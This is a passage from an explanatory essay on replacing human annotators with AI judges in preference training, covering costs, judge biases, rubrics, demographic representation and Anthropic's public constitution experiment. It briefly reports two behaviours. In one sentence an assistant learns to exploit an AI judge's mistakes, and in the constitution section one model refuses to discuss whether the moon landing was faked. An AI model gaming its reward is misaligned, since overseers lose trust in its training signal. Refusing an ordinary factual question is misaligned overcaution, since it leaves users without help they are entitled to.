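| Human choices the reward model predicted: helpfulness | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Human choices the reward model predicted: harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% |

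The reward models trained on human labels predicted people's choices better than those trained on AI labels, but evaluators who directly compared the resulting assistants liked them equally well for summaries and helpfulness. Training on both kinds of label at once was no better than using human labels alone.

Lee and colleagues estimate that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67, about 11 times as much. At those prices, labels for Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons would cost $85,000 instead of $950,000. The estimate uses list prices for GPT-4 and Google's annotation service, neither of which supplied the labels in the experiment. It also leaves out the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI judge. Other estimates for a human comparison range from $0.10 to $1.55, so human labels could cost anywhere from less than twice to 26 times as much as AI labels.

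The $0.06 pays for two judgements, one for each order of the answers, because models can favour an answer for its position. The smallest PaLM 2 chose the same position after the swap 56% of the time, and the largest 18%. Averaging the two judgements reduces this bias.

In another version, the AI judge scores each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. There is no reward model to go out of date as the assistant changes, so there is less need for repeated rounds of labelling, though the assistant can still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. When both methods used the same small judge, evaluators preferred this version's summaries to the ordinary method's 60% of the time.

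The models in these experiments are now several generations old, and judging a summary of a Reddit post is easier than judging legal advice. The experiments showed that AI labels can match those of ordinary crowdworkers on routine tasks, but didn't test whether they can match labels from experts or from a group of annotators chosen for diversity.

### Rubrics and automatic checks

A program can sometimes produce comparisons without any judge. In Lambert's example, a user requests a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence begins with "g". A model writes one poem with that condition in its prompt and another without it, and the first becomes the preferred answer. In mathematics, a correct solution can be paired with an incorrect one in the same way.

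Simple rules are much less successful at predicting which answer people prefer. Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, tried rules based on features such as length, readability and offensive words. On Anthropic's human comparisons, preferring the longer answer matched the annotators only 52% of the time, and no rule exceeded 60%. Combining the rules to label more data helped when there were few original labels, but less when there were many.

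Rubrics work for some tasks between these extremes. As Lambert describes, they extend reinforcement learning to subjects where no program can verify the answer. Suppose a rubric for a letter to a landlord gives three points for citing the right law, two for stating the tenant's demand, two for including a deadline and one for a civil tone. If an AI judge finds everything but the deadline, the letter earns six points out of eight, a reward of 0.75.

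If a specialist earns $100 an hour and takes three hours to write a rubric, the rubric costs $300. If an AI judge uses it on 10,000 attempts, the human labour costs three cents per attempt. But if the rubric cites an outdated law, the judge repeats the mistake 10,000 times. An annotator's mistake in a single comparison does far less damage, so rubrics need more careful checking than comparisons.

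### The present mix

In January 2026 Anthropic said that Claude, its assistant, uses a new constitution to construct many kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses. This confirms that Anthropic still uses both the principles and the AI judgements, but the balance between AI judgements and human labels remains unknown, as it was when Lambert wrote.

A developer that uses mostly AI labels still has a reason to buy some human ones, because one model's errors are likely to recur, while errors that annotators make independently tend to cancel out. Suppose an AI judge overestimates the share of people who prefer formal answers by five percentage points. After a million of its labels, the estimate would still be off by five points, which is the typical error from asking 100 randomly chosen people. The developer can have people and the judge label the same small sample, measure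 the difference and correct for it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) surveys recent methods for combining plentiful but biased AI labels with a limited amount of good human data.

Human labels seem likely to add most on contested subjects. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people living in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. In these cases, the model may have correctly applied rules that the participants disliked.

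OpenAI also compared two ways of turning people's answers into proposed changes to the rules. In one, a reasoning model looked for disagreements and drafted changes. In the other, a researcher read the material as a whole. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want the assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read a million people's explanations, and OpenAI expects the manual method to work less well as the number of participants grows.

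### Whose judgements a model reproduces

Replacing annotators with an AI judge could make feedback cheaper, but it could also narrow the range of views represented if the judge agrees with some groups more than others. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash for this bias. They had the models label texts for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness, then compared the labels with those of people whose gender, race and education were recorded.

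Brown and colleagues found little consistent bias. The models agreed more with white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators in one of the toxicity datasets. The estimated probabilities of agreeing with one group rather than another ranged from 0.46 to 0.55, where 0.5 means no bias. Disagreement among the annotators was a far stronger predictor of whether a model agreed with any one of them. They conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern.

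That conclusion is too reassuring for a developer who wants to know how annotators disagree. If three annotators call a comment toxic and two don't, a model that gives one label can agree with at most three of them. It may be equally fair to men and women and still omit the minority opinion every time. The study also combined all non-white annotators into one group, which could hide differences such as those between Black and Asian annotators.

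An obvious remedy is to tell the model acting as judge whose opinion to give. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this on 23 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. The models rated texts for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy on five-point scales, first without being told whose opinion to give and then with an instruction to answer as a member of a particular group. The study compared each model's probabilities for the five ratings with the ratings from real members of that group.

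The score is 1 when the judge's distribution of ratings matches the group's exactly, and it falls with how much probability would have to move, and how many steps, to make them match. Suppose half a group rates a comment 2 and half rates it 4, while the judge is certain the rating is 3. The averages are identical, but all the judge's probability has to move one step out of a possible four, so the score is 0.75.

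The models matched white and college-educated annotators best when the prompt didn't describe the annotator. Adding a description moved models tuned to follow instructions closer to white annotators and men on average, and further from Black and Asian annotators and women. The pattern doesn't follow majority status exactly, since describing someone with a high-school education improved the match and describing someone with a graduate degree worsened it. The loss was greatest on offensiveness. A judge told to answer as a Black person scored 0.074 lower against real Black annotators than the same judge with no description, which is equivalent to moving about 30% of its probability one step further from their answers. For Black women the loss was 0.087.

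The models' ratings seem to reflect stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than average, but describing the judge as Black raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women rated comments only 0.003 above average, but describing the judge as a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039. On politeness, the descriptions did not make the models less accurate for any minority group, mostly because the models had been rating emails as too impolite and almost any description raised their ratings. Models without instruction tuning improved for every group, so Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning causes the problem.

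Each text had about six human ratings in all, so a small group's "distribution" may consist of one or two people's answers. But the judge was tested against the same answers with and without the description, so the difference between its two scores is more reliable than either score. All the tasks were in English, and none involved choosing between an assistant's answers. The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both used the same collections of offensiveness and politeness ratings, and in both, models without a description leaned towards white annotators' ratings, but only Occhipinti and colleagues tested judges told to imitate a group.

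A developer therefore shouldn't hire a narrow group of annotators and rely on a model to simulate everyone else. Coyne's distinction between annotator roles supports the same advice. A model can apply the designers' own judgement to more cases, but its answers are doubtful evidence of what a community thinks, and it has no authority to decide for that community.

### A constitution from the public

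If a model judges the outputs, much of the influence passes from the annotators to whoever writes the model's principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five people as authors, along with several Claude models and many other contributors. Anthropic says it also sought comments from experts in fields such as law, philosophy and theology. This group is much smaller than a typical cohort of annotators, and each member has far more influence.

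The public can also help write the principles. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults how an AI chatbot should behave. The sample resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on one another's statements and could add their own after voting on at least 30, or on all those available. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. If each vote took 20 seconds, the voting would have taken about 210 hours, or a tenth of a full-time working year.

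The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant or offensive statements, which left 275. They then sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, and scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. The cut-off was 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85% of each group agrees. After merging similar ideas, the researchers rewrote the statements that met the cut-off as instructions to an AI judge. For example, "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the most respectful response.

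*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring gives some protection against that. If 95% of a large group and 60% of a group about half its size agree with a statement, about 83% of people overall support it, but it scores only 0.57 and fails. Minorities too small to form their own group don't get this protection. If a religious minority makes up 2% of each group and unanimously rejects a statement that 90% of the others accept, the statement still scores 0.78 and becomes a principle.

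About half the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution, keeping everything else the same, including the human comparisons for helpfulness. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two models performed about equally well in language and mathematics.

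Human evaluators saw little difference in helpfulness between the models. The models' scores on harm differed by 22 Elo points, which means the higher-scoring model would be expected to win about 53% of comparisons. The score is labelled harmlessness in the paper's text but harmfulness in its table, so it isn't clear which model did better, but the difference is small either way.

The public's model answered contentious questions of fact more readily. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. In a survey of political opinions, though, its answers matched those of Americans of every political leaning less well, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this was because it declined to give an opinion more often. The public had asked for an impartial assistant, so a developer who wants to respect people's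 wishes can't assume that a model should copy their opinions.

The project could not directly measure whether the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow any specific principle. The team also left the model to choose between conflicting principles, which is where people would probably disagree most. The survey excluded people who weren't familiar with generative AI, and the recruiting company's tools couldn't balance the sample by race. Even so, a developer could repeat the exercise in 30 countries with very little labour. Comparisons from a diverse cohort would still help show what people choose when they see actual answers, since someone who approves of honesty in principle may not prefer an answer that honestly criticises their own business plan.

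### Fewer hours at a higher price

People still have to write principles, rubrics and hard prompts, and check the AI judge. If the judge agrees with people about 80% of the time, a developer needs about 1,540 independent human judgements to measure that rate to within two percentage points. Measuring it separately for 30 groups takes about 46,000 judgements, or nearly two full-time equivalents at five minutes each. Each group's judgements have to come from its own members, so a developer who wants to check whose opinions the judge reproduces still needs diverse annotators, if only for an audit.

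Whether AI feedback reduces total labour depends on how much specialist work a developer adds. The example below contrasts a programme in which humans make all 1.4 million comparisons with one in which a model makes 95% of them. In it, generalists earn $15 an hour and specialists earn $100.

| Programme | Hours of human work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **People make every comparison** | **117,000** | **$1.75 million** |
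| Model makes 1.33 million comparisons at $0.06 | 0 | $80,000 |
| Generalists make the other 70,000 | 5,800 | $88,000 |
| Specialists write 5,000 rubrics at three hours each | 15,000 | $1.5 million |
| **Total with AI feedback** | **20,800** | **$1.67 million** |

Human work falls by 82%, from 58 full-time equivalents to about 10, while the cost hardly changes. With 30,000 rubrics instead of 5,000, the hours would nearly return to their original level and the cost would exceed $9 million. The growth of the market for expert annotators suggests that developers are spending at least some of their savings from routine judging on experts, though vendors' revenue doesn't show how many hours they sell.
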